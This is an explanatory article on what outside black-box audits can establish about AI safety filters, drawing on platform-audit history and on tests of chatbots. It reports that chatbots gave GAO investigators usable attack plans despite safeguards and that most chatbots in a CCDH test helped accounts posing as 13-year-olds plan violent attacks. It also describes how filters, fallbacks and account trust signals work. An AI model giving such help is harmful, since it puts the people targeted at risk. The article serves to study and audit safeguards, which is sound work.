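# What external black-box audits can reliably establish about deployed AI safety filters

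## Safety filters and black-box audits

A safety filter is any part of a deployed AI service that blocks, alters or redirects requests or answers on safety or policy grounds. The term covers both separate programs that screen incoming or outgoing text and the model's own trained refusals. Providers, the companies that run AI services, describe their filters only in part, so outsiders have to test how a filter behaves by sending prompts, recording the responses and inferring the rest. A black-box audit is a study that judges a system only from its inputs and outputs.

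Two attempts at a question cannot establish why a filter blocked it the first time or whether it would block it again. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong skills in hacking and biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist asked it "What is protein?" the next day, and the service passed the question to a less capable model. By the time the journalist wrote the article, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the filter in between, the first result may have been due to randomness in the system, or other text in the conversation may have contributed to the block. The filter may also have been working as intended, since Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries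 blocked.

### The path of a request

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most closed models offered to developers come with built-in input and output filters or a step that rewrites prompts. The sequence below is pieced together from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published. A given service may skip some steps or run them in a different order.

A safety filter's response can depend on the account that sends the prompt. Anthropic considers "a range of account trust signals" when it tunes its safeguards, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk. Both companies also run programmes that give vetted professionals looser filters. Two ordinary users can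 therefore send the same prompt, get different answers and have no way to tell that their accounts made the difference.

Next, an input classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into permitted and forbidden kinds, scores the request. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models. They cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a classifier. At OpenAI, an additional check may delay the answer. The user sees a pause, then either the answer or a short notice that the service cannot show it.

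A request that passes the input filter reaches the model, which may still decline it because of its training. This refusal arrives as ordinary prose and can be outright (hard moderation) or take the form of an evasive, partial or redirected answer (soft moderation). Soft moderation is easy to mistake for a poor answer. Training alone does not stop every harmful request. In OpenAI's own tests with prompts designed to get past its cybersecurity safeguards, the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

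An output classifier scores the answer while the model is writing it. If it fires halfway, the text breaks off.

After a block, the service can also rerun the request on a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. In Claude's apps, a notice announces the switch, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked without a fallback. In the API, which programmers use to reach the model, the service switches models only if the customer has configured it to. Otherwise the program receives a response marked "refusal". Both a classifier's block and the model's own refusal carry this mark (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). Another field can name the classifier responsible, but it is sometimes empty, so the response may not show which layer acted.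 If fallback is on and the block comes before the first word of a streamed answer, nothing in the stream marks the switch, and the programmer has to check the usage record to learn which model replied.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that it would quietly degrade answers to prompts that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. After an outcry, it replaced this plan late the next day with a visible switch to a weaker model. Under the original plan, an auditor who counted refusals would have recorded the degraded answers as ordinary ones.

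The last step, restricting access, comes after the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for programmers, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If such requests continue, usually past seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary loss of access when suspicious activity passes "defined thresholds". OpenAI does not publish the values of these thresholds.

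An audit of a safety filter involves sending many risky-looking requests, which can itself change the result. An early version of an OpenAI help page explained that a high volume of such requests could bring additional checks on every later request from the account, including requests on unrelated subjects, and that activity in the company's coding tool could affect ChatGPT. The later version, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, leaves that explanation out. Such disclosures help an auditor plan a test, but the auditor cannot count on them being complete or staying up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits with inside access, acknowledges that details about safeguards also help people break them, which gives providers a reason to withhold such details.

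### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier typically turns a text into a score, say between 0 and 1, that expresses how strongly the text resembles forbidden material. The threshold is the score above which that verdict turns into a block. Wherever the provider sets it, some errors remain. Over-blocking means stopping what the policy allows, and under-blocking means letting through what it forbids. Suppose that users send 1,000 allowed requests and 100 forbidden ones (the numbers are invented):

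| Threshold | Allowed requests blocked, of 1,000 | Forbidden requests let through, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 40 |

Raising a filter's threshold blocks fewer harmless requests but misses more harmful ones, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors, the provider needs a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology filter and retrained the filter. In the company's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, while the filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. An outsider who sent only harmless questions would have seen fewer blocks, but couldn't have told whether Anthropic had improved the classifier or just raised the threshold on the old one.

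The share of blocks that are mistakes also depends on the mix of requests. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented filter makes 124 blocks, of which 40, about a third, are mistakes. If the number of allowed requests rises to 10,000 and everything else stays the same, the filter makes 484 blocks, of which 400, or 83%, are mistakes. The complaint that most of a filter's blocks hit innocent users can therefore be true of a fairly accurate filter, if forbidden requests are rare enough.

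People can also disagree about what counts as an error. Anthropic deliberately blocks some content that it considers very likely benign, as a safety margin. It calls these blocks false positives, even though they follow from its design. An auditor who reports over-blocking has to say which standard the blocks violate: the provider's published policy, its apparent intention, or the auditor's own view of what is harmless.

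### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. The rest of an answer tends to follow its opening, which may be an apology in one run and a definition in another. The service can therefore refuse a prompt once and answer it a minute later, even though nobody has changed anything.

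Answers to the same prompt can still vary at temperature zero, even though the software then always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the arithmetic. Server load can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the software picks, and users can't see or control that load.

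In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how consistently four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's surrounding filters, refuse harmful requests. Larsen sent each model 876 harmful prompts under 20 settings, combining four temperatures with five random seeds, and sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts changed category at least once. That range includes changes in temperature, which a user of a chat page usually cannot control. With the temperature fixed at zero, 5% to 12% of prompts still changed category across the five seeds, and at the highest temperature about 13% to 24% did. Requests touching on copyright were by far the least stable, and those about self-harm were the most stable. Most prompts stayed in the same category every time, so a single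 test is often right, but it cannot show whether a prompt is one of the unstable ones.

Some of that instability comes from how refusals are measured. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use the term "judge" for whatever decides whether a response counts as a refusal. The judge can be a person, a list of telltale phrases or another AI model. When Larsen had a different AI model judge the same responses, the share of unstable prompts for one of the four models fell from 32% to 27%.

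Results from a commercial service can also vary between runs because an output classifier scores the text the model writes, which can change each time even if the classifier's rule is fixed. Repeating a prompt within one conversation doesn't solve this. Bricken and colleagues warn that the refused text stays in the conversation's history and triggers the block again, so ten retries in one chat are closer to one test than to ten.

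### What separates a black-box audit from other tests

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI auditing as systematically assessing a black-box system through controlled experiments on its inputs and outputs, ideally by independent third parties. The method grew out of audits of search engines and other online platforms.

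Red teaming is the search for flaws by people acting as attackers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) offers nearly the same working definition. Red teamers try whatever seems most likely to succeed, so how often they succeed is a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter the flaw.

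Benchmarking runs a fixed set of prompts with a fixed scoring rule, usually to compare models. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that red teaming is different because benchmark datasets measure harms that people already understand, while a red team can look for new ones. A black-box audit may use a benchmark's prompts or a red team's techniques, but it tests the service that users actually get, including its filters.

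Auditors with internal access can use evidence that black-box auditors lack. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish white-box access to the model's weights and inner workings, grey-box access to part of them, and "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the provider's own test results. These labels are not settled, and in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) a grey-box investigator has the service's logs and hidden instructions but none of the model's internals. Those logs would probably be more useful than the weights for determining which filter stopped a request. *Frontier AI Auditing* reserves the word "audit" for work with "deep, secure access to non-public information" and calls outside studies unprivileged assessments. The distinction matters because an auditor with inside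 access can verify a provider's account of its filter, while an outsider can only check whether the filter's behavior is consistent with that account.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum an auditor needs, since it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, and that its results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. For safety filters, this guarantee holds only for the account, interface and date of the test, because all three can affect the outcome.

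What an outsider can observe depends on the point of entry:

- The web interface, the chat page that ordinary users see, shows the real product with its notices and model switches. It is slow to test in bulk, and the account's history may leak into the results.
- The API allows thousands of repeatable requests and returns extra fields, such as the reason an answer stopped. Its filters may differ from those elsewhere: OpenAI states that its API safeguards for cybersecurity are not the ones in its coding tool.
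- A few services return scores. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier, takes a text and returns flags and scores by category of harm. Its scores are evidence about the endpoint, and the chat product may rely on other classifiers. François and colleagues point out that some APIs withhold the probability scores that standard measures of accuracy require.
- Open weights let a researcher repeat a test under controlled settings, as Larsen did. They reveal the model's trained refusals and nothing about the filters that a provider adds around it.

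### Seven kinds of claim

Chouldechova and colleagues separate descriptive statements, which summarise test results, from inferential ones, which generalise to untested cases. If one method of attack succeeds in 65% of trials and another in 40%, the difference describes those trials. Claiming that the first method is better in general requires further support. Auditors of safety filters make seven kinds of claim, which the question about protein can illustrate.

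1. A single failure: the service redirected the question on one occasion. This can remain purely descriptive.
2. A rate: the service blocks, say, 5% of elementary biology questions. The figure applies to the defined set of prompts from which the auditor drew the tests, known as the sampling frame.
3. A difference: the service blocks the question more often in Spanish than in English, or more often through the API than on the chat page.
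4. A change: the service blocked the question in June and no longer does, because the provider altered something and not because the draw came out differently.
5. A threshold: blocking begins at a certain score, or once questions about proteins reach a certain level of technical detail.
6. A structure: an input classifier stopped the question, and the model would have answered it. Casper and colleagues hold that black-box access does not allow anyone to study input or output filters separately from the rest of the system.
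7. The absence of a fault: the service never blocks a schoolchild's biology question, or never helps with a weapon. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean result on a test of modest size can be strong evidence where the harm would be frequent, and that for rare harms no ordinary benchmark of feasible size is enough.

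## Study designs and the lessons of platform audits

Researchers tested landlords and employers from the outside long before they tested software. Government economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms*, 2014). In an in-person audit, otherwise similar testers of different races apply for the same flat or job, and the researchers compare how they fare. But two people always differ in more than race, and researchers who expect discrimination may subtly produce it.

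A correspondence test uses written applications instead of people. Researchers write equivalent résumés, put a name such as Emily on some and Lakisha on others, and randomly assign them to employers. Because of the random assignment, the two groups of employers don't differ systematically, so if their reply rates differ by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference.

An auditor who sends a filter two prompts that differ in one word is running a correspondence test on software. Latanya Sweeney ran a similar test on Google search ads in 2013. Searches for Black-sounding names were 25% more likely than searches for white-sounding names to bring up an ad hinting at an arrest record, according to Penn HCI's lecture slides *AI Auditing*.

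The older audits estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, not how any particular landlord behaved. A platform audit sends thousands of tests to one company, so its result describes only that company. The tests can also affect one another, because the platform receives every request and can react to the pattern, whereas a landlord doesn't know what testers asked other landlords.

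### Five designs

Sandvig and colleagues describe five designs for auditing an internet platform. They wrote about search engines and recommendation systems, but each design has a counterpart for chatbots.

In a code audit, the researcher reads the algorithm itself. The paper's precedent is SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. Agents and competitors noticed that the first flight listed was often American's own, even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president then confirmed this before Congress and testified that favouring its own flights was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 US regulators ordered the operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria on request.

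Reading code shows which rules exist, but it may not show what they do. Expert programmers publicly disagreed about how the published part of Reddit's ranking code behaved, and investigators ended up running data through it to find out. Reddit kept one part secret because disclosure can help spammers. For a chatbot, the equivalent is to inspect the filter's written rules, code and weights. A classifier's weights are even harder to read than ranking code, so the auditor would still have to run prompts through the classifier. But with a private copy, the auditor could run as many prompts as needed without alerting the provider or losing an account.

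A survey of users leaves the platform undisturbed and covers what people do there. Its main weakness is that researchers don't assign users to conditions, so a group that reports worse search results may have searched for different things. Memory is also unreliable. Sandvig and colleagues cite survey research in which self-reports differed from measured behaviour with error rates as high as 50%. Screenshots and browser extensions reduce the reliance on memory. A chatbot auditor could ask people about refusals or, better, collect donated chat histories, which would contain questions that no researcher thought of. But the people with the most sensitive questions are probably the least willing to share them, and those who expect a refusal may have stopped asking.

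A scraping audit uses a script to send many queries and record the results. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used one to count 76,897 film micro-genres on Netflix. The researcher controls the wording, timing and number of queries, but the script may send queries that no user would, and far more often than a user would. Most prompt tests through an API are scraping audits. Dai and colleagues took Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and repeatedly asked chatbots to reproduce it. The chatbots refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of these requests, depending on the model. Using encyclopedic text keeps swear words and inflammatory opinions from confounding the result. But few people ask a chatbot to repeat an encyclopedia, so these percentages don't measure how often chatbots refuse ordinary users.

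A sock puppet is an account or browser session that a researcher's program operates while posing as a user. Researchers can give two puppets the same behaviour and vary one trait, including traits that real people may not want to discuss, such as HIV status or poverty. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) used sock puppets to adapt the housing audit to online markets, giving them browsing profiles that suggested a particular race or gender. The method involves deception, puts false data into the platform and often breaches its terms of service. Chatbot auditors could create accounts that differ in stated age, country or saved conversations and send identical prompts from each. Since providers say that account signals affect their filters, this could detect differences that testing from a single account would miss.

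Sandvig and colleagues considered the crowdsourced audit the most promising design. Paid testers or volunteers replace the programs. They perform set tasks on the platform and send in the results. They can also play a role, so researchers keep much of the control they have over a sock puppet, but at a higher cost. To audit a chatbot, researchers might ask 300 people to paste the same question into their own apps, which would cover accounts with real histories. If 20 of them got a refusal, everyone would still need to repeat the question in new conversations to rule out chance.

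### Two answers about YouTube

The largest platform audits concern recommendation systems. Critics had accused YouTube of leading viewers toward extreme politics, and two careful studies using bots reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 sock puppets, each to resemble a viewer with one of five political leanings, from very left to very right. Each puppet watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos with its assigned leaning, then recorded its homepage and followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions 20 times. The researchers estimated a video's leaning by checking which well-known partisan figures were followed by Twitter users who had tweeted about it.

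The first video on the homepage matched the puppet's leaning 65.5% of the time for very-right puppets and 58% of the time for very-left ones. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic accounted for 1.2% of suggestions at the first step of the "up next" trail and 2.5% at the tenth. The videos' average leaning hardly changed along the trail, going from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right puppets on a scale that ends at 1.

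Problematic channels never supplied more than about 2.5% of suggestions, but 36.1% of the puppets encountered at least one. The figures differ because the first is a share of suggestions and the second a share of puppets. Similarly, a filter that blocked 2.5% of questions at random would stop at least one question for about 40% of people who asked 20.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that audits of this kind cannot measure how much partisan viewing the recommender causes, because partisans might watch at least as much partisan material if they ignored the recommendations. To separate the recommender's influence from users' own preferences, the researchers took the viewing histories of 125 real people from a large US panel, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right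 channels.

For each person, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so they had identical watch histories. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had chosen. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, one by always taking the top "up next" video, one by picking at random from the sidebar, and one by picking at random from the homepage. The researchers ran the experiment up to three times per person because YouTube's recommendations vary even between identical accounts.

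On average, the bots that followed YouTube's suggestions watched less partisan material than the bot that copied the person's own choices. The gap was small for people who watched mostly centrist channels and larger for those who watched more partisan ones.

Both studies can be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a committed partisan would pick partisan videos 50% of the time without suggestions, YouTube's suggestions to this person are 30% partisan, and its suggestions to a centrist are 10% partisan. Haroon and colleagues would compare the 30% with the 10% and find that YouTube gives partisans more of what they like, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues would compare the 30% with the 50% and find that YouTube steers partisans toward less partisan videos than they would choose themselves.

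The choice of comparison may not explain the whole difference. Haroon's puppets were not signed in and had watched videos of only one leaning, whereas Hosseinmardi's bots were signed in and had the mixed history of a real person. Haroon's team also scored the partisanship of individual videos, while Hosseinmardi's team scored whole channels. Even the direction of a bias can depend on how researchers define it. Haroon and colleagues found signs of a tilt to the right. But another sock-puppet study, described by Dolan (2023) in *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests*, measured how quickly recommendations led viewers away from extreme content, and they did so faster on the far right than on the far left.

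An auditor of a safety filter also has to choose a comparison. A finding that a chatbot refuses 8% of harmless medical questions describes the service as a whole. To learn how many of those refusals the filter caused, the auditor would need to know how the model would have responded without it, because the model might have declined some of the questions anyway. Hosseinmardi's team could make this kind of comparison by simulating a person who ignored the recommendations, but an outsider usually can't turn off a chatbot's filter.

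### TikTok, and a check against the company's data

TikTok gives users less choice than YouTube because the app picks the next video. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of the app's feed before the election. The researchers created 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks. Each week, 18 of the accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, and the other three, which were neutral, skipped this step. For the next six days, all the accounts watched whatever TikTok recommended. The researchers used software to make the accounts appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia, and classified each video's political slant by combining the votes of three language models.

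Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 12% more material that matched their party than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more material from the opposing party. Differences in likes, views, comments and follower numbers did not explain the gap, although the researchers could not rule out that TikTok uses another measure of popularity they cannot see.

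The researchers could use only 323 of the 567 runs. TikTok's bot detection shut down some accounts, others lost their internet connections, and the researchers dropped pairs that had watched too few videos. If TikTok had shut down one party's accounts more readily, the remaining accounts could have biased the results. The researchers reduced this risk by pairing remaining accounts with opposite training from the same state and week, and by comparing equal numbers of videos. Filter auditors face a similar problem when the provider suspends some test accounts partway through, because those accounts may have faced the strictest treatment.

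In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat older TikTok audits. The attempt took five months and about nine person-months of work. The published code for one study lacked essential parts, and the link to another study's code no longer worked. The team ran its bots more than three years after the main study it was repeating, and got different results. The earlier work had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in the new tests, how long a bot watched a video seemed to matter more than following or liking.

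Likes and follows might have seemed weak because TikTok had changed its algorithm, but the researchers found another possible explanation in the company's own records. They requested their bots' data under European data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The viewing histories matched the bots' activity almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected. The bots' likes and follows may therefore have seemed weak because TikTok didn't use the ones made on the website, although the missing records don't prove that the recommender ignored them.

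### An experiment on Chinese censorship

The closest precedent for a safety filter audit is probably a study of social media censorship. *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014) describes a method for finding out what Chinese websites remove. Earlier researchers had collected published posts and checked which ones disappeared. They could not see posts that an automated system had held back before publication, so their samples contained only text that had already passed one filter.

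King and colleagues wrote their own posts to get around this. They opened two accounts at each of 100 sites and, over three rounds in 2013, submitted 1,200 unique posts about events then in the news. Some posts were about collective action, such as protests, and others were about government policies or scandals without any protest. Within each topic, some posts supported the government and others criticised it. The team randomised which combination each account submitted and in what order. It used the same keywords in the versions it compared, had the same people write them and kept every post between 100 and 200 characters, so that vocabulary, style and length could not explain a difference. Then it checked from computers inside and outside China whether the posts had appeared and whether they stayed up.

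Posts about collective action were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than other posts. Whether a post supported or criticised the government made almost no difference. This result contradicted the common belief that Chinese censors mainly suppress criticism of the state.

The team also set up its own social media site by buying a web address, renting server space and installing one of the most popular Chinese discussion forum programs. No one outside the team could post there. The researchers could then read the software's documentation and ask its support staff how to satisfy the government, since answering such questions was part of the staff's job. They learned that the program did not review posts by default, but a site's owner could set it to hold back posts by keyword, user, internet address or time of day. The company advised hiring two or three censors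 for every 50,000 users.

Each site chose its own settings, which explained why earlier investigators had reported conflicting lists of forbidden keywords. Installing the software revealed what a site could do, but finding out what the 100 sites did required the experiment. Similarly, downloading a moderation classifier does not show how a chatbot's filter works, because the provider may have configured its own filter differently or built another one.

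Together, the two methods also let King's team separate automated review from human censorship. Automated review held back 40% of the posts, and 63% of those never appeared, or about a quarter of all submissions. Yet it accounted for almost none of the extra censorship of protest posts. It relied mainly on crude keyword matching and, if anything, held back slightly more posts that supported the government than posts that criticised it. The extra censorship came from human censors, who read posts both before and after publication. A filter can therefore affect a large share of messages but have little influence on which kinds finally get through. The team could tell the stages apart because the sites usually announced that a post was under review, whereas chatbots often provide less information about their filtering.

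### Threats to validity

An audit's result can be accurate for the test but wrong about the platform. The studies above and a few others show several ways this happens.

Artificial users may fail to trigger the behaviour that an audit is meant to test. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes an audit that created 25 accounts. In a pilot, accounts passively watched partisan videos, but TikTok's recommendations did not adapt meaningfully. Without the pilot, the team might have concluded that TikTok treats partisans alike. It changed the training and checked each account's recommendations to confirm that TikTok had picked up the intended leaning. Ibrahim's accounts did get partisan feeds just by watching, so the amount of training or the date may matter. Likewise, an auditor testing whether a chatbot's filter treats teenagers differently should first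 confirm that the service has registered the account's age.

Personalisation makes it hard to say what "the platform" does. When Mosnar and colleagues ran two bots that behaved identically, the hashtags in their feeds overlapped by only 10% on average. Without that baseline, the team could have mistaken ordinary variation for an effect of a bot's location or likes. Companies also deliberately give different people different versions of a product. In August 2026, senators questioned TikTok about an experiment that had held back an algorithm safety feature (Bell, 2026). If a chatbot provider tested a new filter on a tenth of its accounts, an auditor with one account would probably miss it, while an auditor with two accounts might have one in each group and attribute the difference to whatever trait distinguished them.

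Carry-over occurs when an earlier test affects a later one. Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured it by having bots watch far-right videos and then switch to videos from a centrist person's history. YouTube's sidebar adjusted within about 30 videos, but the homepage still showed a few far-right videos after 90. An audit that reused the bots too soon would have measured a mixture of both histories. With a chatbot, the earlier material can persist in the conversation, in a saved memory or in the provider's assessment of the account. Starting a new conversation removes only the first. Randomising the order of the prompts keeps carry-over from always favouring the same side of a comparison, and separate accounts can reduce it further.

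Platforms also change while a study is running. TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times during Mosnar's experiments, and the team had to repair its bots each time. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to collect data until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but TikTok stepped up its bot detection in November, which ended the study early. "This algorithm is a moving target," Haroon says of YouTube in UC Davis' *How automated YouTube recommendations foster polarization*. His team kept a few sock puppets running for months to record how recommendations shifted. The order of testing therefore matters. If an auditor sends a chatbot all the English prompts one week and all the Spanish ones the next, a filter update in between will look like a difference between languages. Alternating the languages throughout would expose both to the update.

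How researchers score results can change the finding even when the data stay the same. Mosnar and colleagues compared feeds in different countries by their hashtags. When they measured the share of hashtags that two videos had in common, similarity was about ten times lower between countries than within the United States. When they counted two videos as similar if they shared at least one hashtag, similarity was around 65% between countries and 80% to 90% within the US. Filter auditors face a similar choice when they decide whether a vague or partial answer counts as a block.

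Even a well-run test may not describe what happens to real users. Haroon's puppets accepted every "up next" suggestion, and the paper acknowledges that it has no data on what people actually click. Hosseinmardi's bots improved on this by starting from real viewing histories, but those histories came only from desktop computers, and the bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. Filter audits have a similar gap between the prompts researchers write and the questions people ask. Carefully worded test questions can show that a filter makes mistakes, but how often those mistakes affect users depends on how many users ask something similar, and in what words.

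## What a single failure or refusal proves

One documented failure refutes the claim that a filter always blocks a certain kind of request. Showing that the filter failed at least once requires no sampling frame, and the finding remains true however often the filter worked on other occasions.

A single failure doesn't show how often a filter fails. Suppose a filter has a 1% chance of letting through each forbidden request. Someone who sends 300 such requests has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the filter failed a tenth as often, they would need to send 3,000 requests to have the same chance. Both tests could produce the same screenshot, and readers couldn't tell which filter was better without knowing the number of attempts.

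A single refusal disproves the claim that a service never refuses a question, but otherwise shows only that a refusal is possible. In Larsen's tests of small open-weight models, a single run agreed with the verdict from repeated runs 92.5% of the time. But people tend to publish the refusals that surprise them, and those may come disproportionately from prompts whose results vary between runs.

### Four chatbots, tested once each

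The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026 and released the results in November. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them as the four most used AI platforms at the time. The investigators randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a homemade bomb and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that they ran the test once on each platform and labelled the results A to D without saying which company was which.

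GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, which refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. Yet in less than 12 hours, each platform also gave information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

A transcript can settle whether a chatbot wrote a plan, but whether the plan would work is a matter of judgement. GAO's investigators consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the suggested sites. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that they found mistakes: one platform had put roads in the wrong place, and at another site high walls would have made the targets hard to see. GAO could not safely check every step. It called a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out, which doesn't mean the attack would succeed.

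News reports could accurately say that the safeguards had failed. The summary of Dille's *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026) says they "failed to prevent" the investigators from developing detailed plans. It is equally accurate to say that the safeguards fired, because a filter can fire at one moment in a conversation that still ends with the investigators having a detailed plan.

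In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa gives further details from the GAO report. One company suspended the investigators' account only after testing had ended and they had the information. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. OpenAI told GAO that three of the 325 ChatGPT responses it had reviewed, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. The ChatGPT conversation as a whole still produced a usable plan, so an auditor has to say whether "failure" refers to a response or a conversation.

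The investigators planned to stop each test once the platform gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. A test that ends at the first success puts an upper limit on the effort required, but it can't show how often such attempts succeed. This team needed less than 12 hours per platform. That limit is more informative than the failure alone, because GAO had already warned in its December 2025 *Science & Tech Spotlight* that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards. The limit applies only to people with similar skills, and GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

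GAO also says that the information was not new but that the platforms combined it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The test supports the claim about time less well, because measuring the time saved would require a comparison group of people who attempted the same planning without a chatbot.

Readers can't rank the companies from these results. All four tests ended the same way, and even if GAO published the names behind the letters, any difference between platforms A and C could come from the scenario instead of the company. Random assignment prevented the investigators from giving a harder scenario to a company they distrusted, but with one test per platform, it could not even out luck or the difficulty of the topic.

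### Ten chatbots and users posing as 13-year-olds

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran a larger test with CNN in late 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, the researchers created accounts for two fictional 13-year-olds, one in the US and one in Ireland. They ran 18 scenarios about school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of places of worship on ten chatbots and collected 720 responses, an average of 72 per chatbot.

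Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% of the tests and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude also discouraged violence in 76% of its responses.

There were too many failures to dismiss the result as one lucky hit after hundreds of attempts. But CCDH's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, says the eight chatbots were "regularly willing" to assist, which is a claim about frequency. That claim holds for CCDH's 18 scenarios, and how far it applies beyond them depends on how the researchers chose them. Gizmodo found the report eye-opening but limited in scope and statistical rigour.

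CCDH also argued that the results prove effective safety measures exist. The argument is sound for refusals, because if two chatbots usually refuse such requests, it is possible to build one that does. But the scenarios don't test whether a chatbot also refuses harmless requests, so one that refused everything, including homework questions, would have got a perfect score.

Claude did comparatively well in CCDH's test, and a few months later it was one of the four platforms that gave GAO usable information. The versions may have differed, but the two results would be compatible even for the same version, because a filter can refuse most dangerous requests and still fail against a persistent tester.

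### Checking published promises

When a provider has published a promise, an auditor can look for a case that breaks it. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, settings and filters for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for children, sent more than 4,000 prompts from test accounts, about half before the launch and half after. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

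How much a single failure refutes depends on the wording of the promise:

| What OpenAI published | What the testers recorded | What this refutes |
|---|---|---|
| The model should not enable first-person violent role-play for under-18s, even if it is non-graphic | ChatGPT stated a limit and then continued the violent scene | That the model always follows this rule |
| Linked parents receive alerts "in limited high-risk situations" | More than a dozen new accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly, and no alert came | That explicit disclosures always trigger an alert, which OpenAI had not promised |
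| Reminders "may encourage breaks" | Two reminders appeared in nearly 2,000 prompts | Nothing, because "may" allows any number |
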